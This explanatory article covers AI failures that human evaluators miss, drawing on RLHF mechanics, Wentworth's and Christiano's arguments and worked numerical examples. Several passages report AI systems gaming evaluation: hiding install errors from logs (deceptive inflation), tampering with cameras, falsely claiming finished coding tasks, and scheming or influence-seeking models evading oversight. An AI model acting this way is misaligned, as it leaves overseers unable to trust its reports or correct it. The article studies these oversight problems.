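# AI failures that human evaluators cannot recognize as failures

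## How human judgment is used to train and correct AI systems

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting how a passage continues. Developers first train them on a very large body of text, but after this stage a model does not yet answer questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he was still revising in September 2026. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with loosely related web text. Developers turn such a model into an assistant in a second phase, post-training, which requires some signal of which answers are good. No formula provides that signal for a letter, a summary or a piece of advice, so developers ask people to judge the answers.

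An *evaluator* (many papers write rater, reviewer or annotator) is a person whose judgment of an AI output developers use to train, test or accept it. A *failure* is an output that falls short of what people wanted from it, whether or not anyone notices. A *missed failure* is a failure that an evaluator accepts as a success. Evaluators could catch some missed failures by taking more care. An *unrecognizable failure* is one that the available evaluators would still accept after reasonable effort.

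### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known way to build evaluators' judgments into a model, trains the model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Researchers applied an early form to Atari games in 2017, and later work on language models builds on the method OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022.

Developers first collect good answers to a range of requests and train the model to imitate them. People used to write most of these answers, but according to Lambert, stronger AI models now produce better ones than most human writers can supply at scale.

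Next, evaluators compare responses. If a tenant asks for a summary of a twelve-page lease, for example, the model writes two and an evaluator says which is better. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models should use stored information about a user, participants saw two responses to a query side by side and chose among five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no middle option, and its researchers then reduced each choice to better or worse before training on it. Comparison is attractive because telling a good answer from a bad one is usually much easier than writing a good one. But the winning answer is often only better than its rival, not correct, so one lease summary can win even when both are wrong. Lambert calls this limit subtle but important.

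Evaluators cannot read the huge number of answers that training generates, so developers build a substitute. A *reward model* is a second model, usually a copy of the first with a small addition, that takes a request and an answer and returns a single number. Developers fit it to the comparisons with a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

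P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scored answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability it gives to the choices evaluators actually made. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score of 3 does not by itself show whether an answer is good.

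In the last stage, the language model answers many requests, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates what people want, and training heavily on its scores can raise them without improving the answers.

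No person needs to read anything at this stage of training. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, used requests from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons, but left out the collection's answers and people's choices between them. An openly available reward model produced every score, so any human judgment in that stage came through the reward model.

RLHF works well when measured by human preference. In OpenAI's 2022 tests, people preferred the outputs of models trained with RLHF to those of much larger models trained without it. But post-training no longer relies on RLHF alone. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program, rather than a human evaluator, checks whether the final answer is correct. Lambert sees most of the recent innovation in this method, and sees RLHF's role as training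 for style and for preferences that are hard to write down.

### The correction cycle

RLHF is one part of a longer cycle in which a developer tests the model, notices a failure, diagnoses its cause, changes something and tests again. In the lease example, a tester or a complaining tenant might notice that the model's summaries keep leaving out notice periods. The developer looks for a cause, which may be that the evaluators liked short summaries or that the comparisons contained hardly any legal documents. The developer then rewrites the instructions to evaluators, buys new comparisons, retrains both models and tests the result on new leases.

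According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), RLHF in production is "rarely a single pass", and developers keep updating the comparisons, test prompts, safety policies and reward models. In Lambert's example of a data contract, a vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks. The developer uses the early batches to work out what it wants, expects to discard a good part of them, and hopes that the data visibly improves the model by the fourth or fifth week. Meta went through 14 stages of collection for Llama 2. Comparisons work best when they use outputs from the model in training or a closely related one, so evaluators judge a changed model's answers in each round.

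Some AI failures can be detected without human judgment. A few lines of code can check whether every sentence in a poem starts with the letter g, if that was the instruction, or whether a sum or a program's output matches a known correct answer. No such test exists for a lease summary or a piece of medical advice, so training and correction depend on what human evaluators, or AI models standing in for them, notice.

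People outside AI companies can see little of this process. Lambert points out that they cannot check whether a model's behavior matches the instructions its evaluators received.

### Right, rated right, and predicted to be rated right

Descriptions of RLHF can easily confuse whether an output is correct, whether a person rates it correct, and what rating the reward model predicts. Suppose a lease requires three months' notice and a summary wrongly says two. An evaluator who checks the rent and the dates but skips the notice clause approves the summary. The reward model, trained on many approvals of similar summaries, gives it a high score. The developer has a record of the approval and the score, but not of the error.

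Errors by the reward model and errors by the evaluators need different fixes. If the reward model gives a high score to something evaluators would reject, more comparisons help, because each one is a new example of what evaluators would say. If the evaluators themselves approve something wrong, more comparisons by the same people under the same conditions only train the reward model to reproduce the mistake more exactly.

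Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, put the gap between right and rated right into symbols. They assume that a person cares about certain features ω of an AI system's behavior, and cares about each to a degree R(ω). If λ(ω) is the extent to which a feature is really present, the behavior's true worth to that person is

G = Σ λ(ω) · R(ω).

The evaluator, however, responds to what they believe they saw. With ε(ω) for the extent to which the evaluator believes the feature is present, the feedback is

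G_O = Σ ε(ω) · R(ω).

The person's values, R, are the same in both lines, so any error in the feedback comes from the difference between λ and ε. Lang and Forré describe a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watched a video and sometimes believed the hand had gripped the ball when it was only in front of it. If a successful grasp has value 1 and nothing else counts, then in those cases λ is 0 and ε is 1, so behavior worth 0 earned feedback of 1. Seeing more does not always remove the difference, because a person may read every line of an attempted proof and still lack the competence to tell whether it is correct.

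People's ratings can also change over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. The sample was small, but the researchers responded to the inconsistency by testing models only on judgments in which people had called one response much better. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some recorded ratings express no preference at all.

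### Accepted and rejected outputs

To measure how often evaluators make mistakes, researchers compare their judgments with *gold labels*, which are answers that someone establishes independently of the evaluators and hides from them. Each accept-or-reject judgment then has one of four results. This table uses invented numbers for an evaluator who judges 200 answers, 150 of which are right.

| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects | Total |
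|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 135 | 15 (wrongful rejections) | 150 |
| Answer is wrong | 20 (missed failures) | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 155 | 45 | 200 |

The *miss rate* is the share of failures that evaluators accept, here 20 of 50, or 40%. A *wrongful rejection* is a correct output that an evaluator marks as a failure, and the evaluator does this to 15 of the 150 correct answers, or 10%. The evaluator agrees with the gold label on 165 of 200 answers, and this 82.5% agreement rate looks good even though the evaluator accepted 40% of the failures.

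The miss rate also differs from the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is 20 of 155, or about 13%. Suppose the developer improves the model so that 190 of 200 answers are right, and the evaluator accepts right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. The evaluator now accepts 171 right answers and 4 wrong ones, so only about 2% of accepted answers are wrong, but the miss rate is still 40%. Without gold labels, the developer has only the bottom row of the table, 155 accepted and 45 rejected, which is compatible with any number of missed failures from 0 to 155.

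The term *false positive* has two opposite meanings in the research literature. Many papers use it for a missed failure, because "positive" means the evaluator judged the output correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses "false positive rate" in this sense, for the rate at which people accepted wrong answers. In work that looks for faults, such as code review or monitoring for misconduct, "positive" commonly means "found a problem", so a false positive is a wrongful rejection and a missed failure is a false negative.

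Gold labels also contain errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, assembled 3,957 questions on safety-relevant matters such as deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. They reviewed more than forty candidate collections and kept eight, requiring among other things that at least 90% of the labels be accurate. That threshold is sensible because well-labelled data are scarce, but in a set of 200 answers it would allow 20 wrong labels, as many as the missed failures in the table above. A miss rate measured against such labels therefore has a margin of error that the headline percentage may not show.

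### Who the evaluators are and how long they take

OpenAI chose its evaluators for InstructGPT partly by how closely they agreed with its own researchers. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), agreement below 75% counted against a candidate but did not automatically rule them out. The evaluators were in effect substitutes for the researchers, who could not have done as much of this work themselves.

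Lambert reports that professional workforces now produce the comparisons for the most popular models. Specialist companies recruit the workers and sell the data, and a developer who wants mathematicians or programmers has to book them weeks ahead. Many published experiments use crowd workers, whom researchers hire by the task through online platforms. Shi and colleagues, for instance, recruited through Prolific, paid participants $15 for an estimated hour of work, and analyzed 35,613 judgments from 416 people. The most common answer among three raters working without AI assistance matched the reference answer on 62.5% of the questions. Shi and colleagues had deliberately chosen material on which both people and models make mistakes, so the figure does not estimate how well evaluators do on ordinary work.

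Ordinary users also evaluate answers when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a chat application, or choose which of two answers they prefer. Depending on the application, the company may train on those clicks or only use them to compare models.

AI models now also do a large share of the judging. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human comparison costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while an AI model's verdict costs less than a cent. He describes human data as noisy with little bias, and AI judgments as consistent but prone to systematic bias. He adds that frontier companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

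How long a person spends on each judgment is harder to establish, since Lambert ranks the collection of preference data among the most opaque parts of the process. Published experiments give a rough idea. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed four annotators who compared pairs of long answers to deliberately difficult questions. With outliers removed, choosing between two answers took 419 seconds on average, about seven minutes. Marking the good and bad passages as well raised the average to only 455 seconds, presumably because the annotators spent most of their time reading. Even with that much time, the four agreed only moderately on which answer was better (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators between three and ten minutes to decide whether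 an answer was correct.

These times are consistent with the prices. At the $15 an hour that Shi and colleagues paid, a seven-minute comparison costs about $1.75 in wages, near the lower end of Lambert's range even before a vendor adds its margin. A ten-dollar judgment could pay for forty minutes of the same person's time or a few minutes of an expert's, and it is impossible to tell which from the price alone.

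## The argument that only noticed failures get fixed

People can't fix a failure that nobody has noticed. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (John Wentworth, 2022) uses this observation to argue that repeated fixing will probably not be enough to make very capable AI safe. Wentworth calls the cycle of noticing and fixing failures the "iterative design loop". He posted the piece on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want.

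The argument has four steps:

1. Repeated fixing works on problems that people can see.
2. People fail to see some problems.
3. Training an AI system on human approval fixes some problems and makes the remaining ones harder to see.
4. So the visible problems can vanish while real ones persist, and the developers get no warning.

Wentworth bases his claim that repeated fixing works on the general record of engineering. He infers that humanity probably survives in any future where repeated fixing works on advanced AI, and that researchers should therefore concentrate on futures where it fails.

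Wentworth says that people can probably fix a problem as long as they can see it, which leaves open what happens to problems they cannot see. Suppose a developer finds that its model's lease summaries omit notice periods, and retrains the model on more legal documents. The new model may also stop misreading repair clauses that no tester ever checked. The argument therefore needs the stronger claim that unnoticed problems mostly remain after noticed ones are fixed, which Wentworth does not defend separately.

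People clearly overlook some problems. Wentworth's examples include a home fusion generator that someone could turn into a bomb, a medieval lord who knows nothing about gunpowder, and leaded gasoline. In each case, people do not know what to look for.

### The software executive

The step about human approval is the most contested. To explain it, Wentworth imagines a software executive who is worried about errors in the company's product. The executive pays developers a bonus for changes that lower the rate of error messages on a dashboard, and docks their pay for changes that raise it. Developers can earn the bonus by fixing a bug, but they can also earn it by deleting the line of code that reports the bug, which is less work. Before long the software fails silently. Customers have the same trouble as before, and later more of it, because problems the executive cannot see pile up.

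Wentworth argues that RLHF creates the same incentive. A system can earn a good rating by doing the task or by making it look done. Training reinforces whatever people approve of, including behavior they approve of by mistake, so deception can arise without anyone intending it. His example is the simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp the ball. That system was very limited, so the effect does not require a highly capable one.

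He calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" because it is the only alignment method he knows of that makes problems less visible. The word "uniquely" is hard to reconcile with the rest of his post, which also describes organizations that see a problem, train against it without finding its cause, and end up with a version of the problem that is harder to notice. Any developer who keeps the model versions that testers like and discards the others applies some of the same pressure, even without RLHF.

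The training process also has something like the executive's dashboard. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes cases in which the usual training measurements look healthy while the model gets worse. In one, the reward model's score rises and the drift from the starting model stays within its limit, but the outputs move away from what people prefer. Developers discover this only if they collect careful human comparisons. Evaluators would reject those outputs if they saw them, whereas Wentworth's argument also concerns outputs they would approve.

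### Goals that are easy to measure

Wentworth said that his conclusion depended heavily on a passage he quotes from Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF, begins with the example of a voter named Bob. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep the ones that work, because it is easy to find out whether Bob has been persuaded. The same method doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because there is no quick test of whether she would help create the society he wants.

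Christiano gives other pairs in which the first goal is easier to measure than the second: reducing reported crimes versus preventing crime, raising reported life satisfaction versus helping someone live a good life, and increasing wealth on paper versus increasing real control over resources. Institutions already favor the measurable goal in each pair. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between the two kinds of goal, because it can search a huge number of strategies for the ones that score well.

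Christiano then describes how this might go wrong in a police force that automated systems help to run. The force reduces complaints, at first mostly through better police work, but eventually by suppressing complaints and hiding its own failures. For a while, people notice such distortions, choose better measures and impose restrictions. But as the systems grow more complex, supervising them becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning and also comes to depend on trial and error with some easily measured target. He thinks there may be no single point at which people agree that things have gone wrong.

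In a comment under the post, Christiano wrote that developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people by training the systems to do things that lead to videos people rate as acceptable. But the videos, he wrote, would still look fine even after society had lost its way, and the facts needed to see the problem would be too complicated for people to understand.

Christiano's scenario plays out across a whole economy, whereas the software executive's problem could arise in one training run. Wentworth uses the executive's problem to contrast alignment with ordinary engineering. Engineers usually know what they want from a bridge or an engine, so they can test whether they have it. In alignment, working out what people want is part of the problem, and he argues that people cannot work this out by trial and error.

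### A sudden jump, or a model that deceives

Wentworth names two better-known reasons why the loop might fail. The first is fast takeoff, a sudden jump in capability. Developers would have to get the first system after the jump right on the first try. They might recognize its failure but have no chance to use what they learned. A commenter on the post suggested, and Wentworth agreed, that the underlying problem is irreversible catastrophe, because developers may run out of rounds before they fix a failure, even when progress is slow.

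The other reason is deliberate deception, in which a model has aims of its own and behaves well during testing so that developers will trust it. In the second half of *What failure looks like*, Christiano imagines a closely related danger, in which training happens to produce systems that seek influence. These systems would score well in training because that is a good way to gain influence, and would stop cooperating once cooperation no longer helped them.

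The argument about noticed failures does not depend on a sudden jump in capability or a scheming model. It applies even to a lease summarizer that improves slowly and has no aims. Slower development would give people more rounds of fixing, but those rounds would not fix a failure that reviewers never notice. A method for detecting lies would not help a reviewer catch a summary that is mistaken but not deceptive.

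### Ten rounds of fixing

A small calculation shows how much the failures reviewers notice can differ from the failures that occur. Suppose a developer's lease summaries have three kinds of failure, each affecting 1% of summaries. Some summaries give wrong amounts, such as the rent, and reviewers notice 50% of these. Some leave out deadlines, and reviewers notice 5%. Some misread the law in ways no reviewer is equipped to recognize, so reviewers notice 0%. After each round of review, the developer makes a fix that reduces each kind of failure by the share reviewers noticed.

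If a kind of failure starts in a share f of outputs and reviewers notice a share p of it each round, then the share remaining after n rounds is f(1 − p)^n. Reviewers would notice p times that share at the next review. The numbers below are per 100,000 summaries.

| Rounds of fixing | Wrong amounts | Missing deadlines | Legal misreadings | All failures | Failures reviewers notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
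| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 550 |
| 1 | 500 | 950 | 1,000 | 2,450 | 298 |
| 5 | 31 | 774 | 1,000 | 1,805 | 54 |
| 10 | 1 | 599 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 30 |

Over ten rounds, the number of failures that reviewers notice falls by about 94%, while the total number of failures falls by about 47%. The reviewers remain exactly as good at spotting each kind of failure, but their miss rate rises from 82% to 98% because the easy failures have gone and the ones that remain are mostly those they always missed. Missing deadlines would take 45 rounds to fall by 90%.

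The gap in this calculation comes entirely from differences in how easy the failures are to notice. The calculation doesn't assume that training hides problems, so the gap would appear even if Wentworth were wrong about RLHF.

The result depends on several simplifying assumptions. Reviewers see a representative sample, never reject a correct summary, and do not get better or worse with practice. Fixes create no new failures, and every failure counts equally, however much harm it does. The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice half of the remaining wrong amounts in each round. If they only ever notice the same glaring half, fixing stalls after the first round. The most important assumption is that a fix removes only as many failures as reviewers noticed. The next table changes some of these assumptions one at a time, again over ten rounds.

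| Change to the assumptions | Fall in noticed failures | Fall in real failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 47% |
| Reviewers notice only the glaring instances of each kind, and the rest stay hidden | 100% | 18% |
| For each failure noticed, the fix removes three of the same kind | 98% | 60% |
| Noticing one failure lets the developer remove the whole kind | 100% | 67% |
| Each round also removes 10% of the legal misreadings | 94% | 68% |
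| Half of the noticed failures turn into failures nobody notices | 94% | 23% |
| All of the noticed failures turn into failures nobody notices | 94% | 0% |

If fixes generalize to other failures of the same kind, the missing deadlines go away much faster, but the thousand legal misreadings stay. To reduce those, a fix has to correct a kind of failure that no reviewer has reported. That can happen when failures share a cause. Training on more legal documents might correct both missing deadlines and misreadings, while telling evaluators to check the rent would not. The last row describes the software executive's company, where every reported error becomes a silent one. In every row, the number the developer can see falls by at least 94%, so the developer cannot tell from it which row describes the product.

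Researchers have run into small versions of this problem when automating code repair. *AutoRefine* (2026) describes a loop that improves an AI judge, which decides whether a proposed code change is correct. The loop learns from changes whose outcomes are already known, and a component called the teacher decides which of them to use. When the judge could not see a reference solution, the teacher set aside most of the failed changes, which left few failures to learn from. On 85 held-out tasks, the improved judge caught 5 of 13 failures, while the starting version had approved everything. When the teacher reviewed the same tasks, it could not explain 12 of the 13 failures from what the judge had seen. The code read as correct, and only hidden tests exposed the fault. Two independent teams of engineers also reviewed 56 tasks without knowing the outcomes, spending about five minutes on each. One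 team recognized 12 of the 20 sound changes and the other recognized 9, and both did worse on the failed ones. The researchers concluded that the material the judge saw was not enough to reveal these failures.

*Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (2026) describes a loop that repaired regular expressions, the patterns programs use to match text, until they passed every hidden test. The researchers then searched around likely weak points, such as empty strings, and found errors in seven of the solutions, roughly a quarter. Since a more determined search found these errors, they were missed rather than unrecognizable, and the developer could feed them back into another round of repair. Both studies are small and rely on automated checks, so they illustrate how a loop runs out of visible failures but don't measure how often people overlook failures.

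### Fixing by degrees

In the comments under Wentworth's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that the argument rests on a false choice between a loop that works and a loop that fails. RLHF fixes some problems and hides others. Ngo proposed a spectrum from fixing that hardly works to fixing that works very well, with a threshold above which humanity survives. Improving RLHF moves developers up the spectrum, but eventually stops helping. Whether it stops before that point is an open question, though Ngo tended to think RLHF would reach the threshold if developers did not overuse it.

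The lease calculation partly supports both sides. If 2,000 failures per 100,000 summaries were tolerable, the developer would get below that limit in the third round, and hidden failures would not matter much. If the limit were 500, the developer would never reach it, because 1,000 legal misreadings would remain after every round.

Wentworth replied that companies already fix the kinds of problems RLHF can fix as part of ordinary business. Customers complain, engineers record bugs, and companies hire testers and train away what the testers find. He argued that alignment researchers who work on RLHF add nothing if this process is enough, and that RLHF does not help if noticing problems is not enough. Their work would matter only in cases between these two, which he thought too unlikely to count. Ngo answered that there could be many such cases. RLHF might work only because people had studied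 it well in advance, or it might fail in ways that led researchers to better methods.

When Ngo pressed him, Wentworth said he put the probability that the loop fails for AGI (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) close to 1. Ngo thought this far too confident, and found it odd to support it with a quotation from Christiano, who considers the effect much less important. Christiano's comments support Ngo's description of his view, since he wrote in 2019 that in his median outcome people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

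Ngo is right that Wentworth's conclusion does not follow from the structure of his argument. The four steps show that real failures can go unnoticed. To conclude that disaster is nearly certain, Wentworth also needs to estimate how many failures will go unnoticed and how dangerous they will be. His examples illustrate the problem but don't measure its size, which would require a way to count failures that reviewers cannot see.

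### Organizations that hide problems and survive

Wentworth also raises an objection to his own argument, which is that real organizations reward people for hiding problems all the time, yet humanity has survived. He fully agrees that organizations do this. Large ones are notorious for it, employees can hide problems without intending to, and the public often learns of a problem only after a disaster. He thinks humanity has survived because it was hard to wipe out the species with twentieth-century technology.

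This reply concedes that the loop still works if disasters reveal hidden problems and people then fix them, but only late and after great harm. Hidden problems are fatal only when nobody can recover from the first disaster, which is the commenter's point about irreversible catastrophe. So the argument gives a solid reason to expect that AI products will keep failures their developers do not know about. It gives a reason to expect extinction only when combined with a separate case that such failures could do irreversible damage before anyone identifies their cause.

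In *What failure looks like*, Christiano suggests that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never experience the medium-sized failure that might be needed to persuade them to pay for an expensive solution.

### Markets, courts and users

Companies that sell bad products lose customers, governments that fail their citizens lose elections, and courts intervene when someone suffers harm. An organization that hides its problems may collapse before those problems grow large enough to threaten anyone else, and its customers and staff move elsewhere. On this view, a paid evaluator is only the first of several checks, and if the evaluator approves a bad answer, the people who use it will find out.

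Users often say nothing about the failures they notice. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used a newer AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to look for failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model marked 63% of the conversations as containing a failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, and the failure was clearly visible in only 12%. The rest were mixed.

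The most common pattern was that the user left without complaining, though many of these users may have known exactly what was wrong. Most of the conversations also contained only one message from the user. Among longer conversations, half of the failures were invisible. But a developer who relies on complaints can't easily tell a dissatisfied customer who leaves silently from a satisfied one.

Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old requests. Failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. Their invisibility means little, because these were single exchanges in which nobody had a chance to object to the new answer. The drop in failures may also be overstated. Potts and Sudhof suggest that their AI annotator could judge the old answers reliably because it was much more capable than the models that wrote them. It had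 no such advantage over the newer models, so it may have missed some of their failures.

The share of failures that users catch depends heavily on how practiced they are with AI. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), a follow-up on similar conversations, 85.6% of failures were invisible among the least practiced users and 22.1% among the most practiced, who questioned answers and asked for changes. The most practiced users also had failures in more of their conversations (64% against 24%), partly because they attempted harder tasks. Multiplying these figures gives an invisible failure in roughly 14% of the most practiced users' conversations and 21% of the least practiced users', a smaller difference than in the share of failures that were invisible. With fluency and conversation length held constant, failures on more complex tasks were less likely to be visible.

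Markets and courts also depend on someone noticing the failure. A tenant who loses a deposit because of a wrong summary will probably trace the loss to its cause, and can complain or sue. Someone who gets slightly worse advice than they could have had usually never finds out. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says that the most likely risk scenarios are ones in which very few people understand the most important domains. Judges and regulators would then have to rely on experts, many of them perhaps AI systems, whose claims nobody else could check.

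Even a problem that people recognize may be hard to undo. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano argued that once AI systems collectively become much more powerful than people, people may have to rely on them, and the systems could block any attempt to reverse course. Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, was more hopeful about the stages before that point. In a comment on Christiano's post, he argued that people who had fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI, and would largely undo harms such as manipulation by systems that maximize clicks. They would need to know which of their systems were fairly well aligned, though, and they would have to judge this partly by whether the outputs looked good to them.

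## What makes an output impossible for a person to judge

A reviewer who misses a wrong notice period in a lease summary could catch it by reading one more clause of the lease. But if the summary faithfully repeats a clause that the law does not allow, a reviewer who is not a lawyer could miss the problem no matter how long they spend reading.

Missed failures can be sorted by what would have revealed them.

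| What would reveal the failure | AI example | Is it unrecognizable? |
|---|---|---|
| More time | An agent claims to have finished a program that does not run | No, the reviewer overlooked it |
| More expertise | A false proof convinces a reader who is not a mathematician | Only if the developer cannot get a mathematician |
| A view of something hidden | An agent suppresses an error message, and the reviewer reads only the log | Only if nobody can reasonably look behind the log |
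| The right question | A generator design works, but someone could turn it into a bomb | Yes, until someone thinks to ask |
| Waiting for consequences | A retirement plan rests on an assumption that fails in twenty years | Yes, if nobody can tell on the day of the rating |
| Nothing people have now | A safety argument uses concepts that no person understands | Yes |

Whether a person can judge an output depends on who is judging and how much effort they can spend, as well as on the output itself. A crowd worker may be unable to recognize a false proof that is obvious to a specialist, so a developer can sometimes solve the problem by hiring the specialist. This does not help when the evidence needed to judge the output does not exist yet.

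When people miss false claims of finished work, it is usually because they lack the time to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. A reviewer can often discover such a lie by running the program. Spending twenty minutes on one report is reasonable, but checking 5,000 reports would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a working year, so reviewers could catch any particular failure but not all of them.

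An output is a borderline case when a reviewer has the time and knowledge to recognize its flaw but may not think to look for it. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI research agent that writes a test for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden aim, and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py". The model under test can then learn from the file name that it is taking a test. Any researcher could fix this in seconds, but a human colleague would be unlikely to make the mistake, so a reviewer may not check for it.

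### Clear criteria and hard-to-supervise tasks

Expertise is most useful when a task has clear criteria for success. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks crisp, meaning that someone can verify the result and experts reliably agree on it. Their examples are proving a mathematical result and writing code for an experiment. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. Hiring involves both kinds of task. A recruiter can check a résumé for five years of Python experience, but not for "strong leadership potential". In *AlphaEval* (2026), a test of AI agents on business work, agents that screened résumés scored higher on quantifiable requirements than on those that called for an overall judgment.

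A check can be unsound even when its criteria are clear. Terminal-Bench is a collection of tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands into a computer, and a program scores the results. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard* (2026) examined proposed tasks that were never added to the collection. Agents passed the ambiguous ones 17% of the time and the broken or inconsistent ones 18%, about as rarely as tasks that may be difficult for legitimate reasons. A low score alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the agent or the test was at fault.

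Fuzzy tasks can be easy to judge. Few people could write down a rule for recognizing a bus in a photograph, but almost anyone can say whether there is one. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the term *hard-to-supervise* for fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Adding reviewers cancels out random mistakes but not shared ones. Suppose 101 reviewers vote independently on whether an answer is right. If each has a 60% chance of judging correctly, the majority is correct about 98% of the time. If the answer misleads people so that each has only a 40% chance, the majority is correct about 2% of the time.

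Bowkis and colleagues focus mainly on overall safety assessments, which estimate how likely a new AI system is to be scheming. Developers cannot safely test for this by giving the system a chance to do serious harm, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much those reveal about the system.

Evaluators also have to combine the evidence, which can go wrong even when every piece is sound. Suppose the odds that a system is scheming start out even, and ten papers each cut those odds in half. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and they provide no evidence when it is false, the probability is about 5%, roughly fifty times higher. A reviewer could check every paper, find no mistakes, and still miss the problem unless they asked what the papers had in common.

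### Evidence the evaluator cannot see

Evaluators can get an easy question wrong when a video doesn't show what they need to see. In an experiment described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), evaluators misjudged whether a robot hand was holding a ball because the robot had placed its gripper between the camera and the ball. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. The researchers also taught a simulated figure to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons of short clips, which took less than an hour of an evaluator's time. A backflip is hard to specify but easy to judge, and the clips showed what the evaluator needed to see.

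*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The system predicts what the cameras will show after each possible series of actions, and a planning program looks for actions whose predicted pictures look good to people. Keeping the diamond safe gives a good picture, but so does tampering with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there. A better camera angle might not solve this, because extra cameras help only if the system's actions cannot affect them too.

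The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* adds the possibility that someone swaps the diamond for a fake. This case is hard to classify because a person who opened the vault would notice a missing diamond but might need a jeweler to spot a good fake. The system may have correctly predicted the tampering, and Christiano and his co-authors ask how to train it to report such predictions.

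*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example to show how hiding a failure can earn better ratings than reporting it. An AI agent installs the drivers for a user's graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on the card. The evaluator sees only the log. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, try CUDA with normal logging, or try CUDA while suppressing any error messages.

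The drivers alone are worth 1 point to the user, and both packages together are worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails, the total is −4, or −5 if the agent hides the failure, because the user dislikes the concealment. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time.

When only the drivers appear in the log, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure. An evaluator who thinks both are equally likely values that log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is better than the −4 for a failure that the agent reports.

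| What the agent does after the drivers | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and suppresses errors | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |

RLHF trains the agent to maximize the evaluator's estimate of its performance, so the agent learns to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the evaluator overestimates the agent's behavior more than they would overestimate the best behavior, which makes the agent look better.

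A more suspicious evaluator would reverse the result. If r is the extra penalty for concealment, normal logging does better once the evaluator puts the probability of a hidden failure above 5/(5 + r). Here r is 1, so the evaluator must be more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. If r were 5, the threshold would be 50%. Lang and colleagues trained agents on the choices of a simulated evaluator, and the agents' behavior switched at the predicted threshold.

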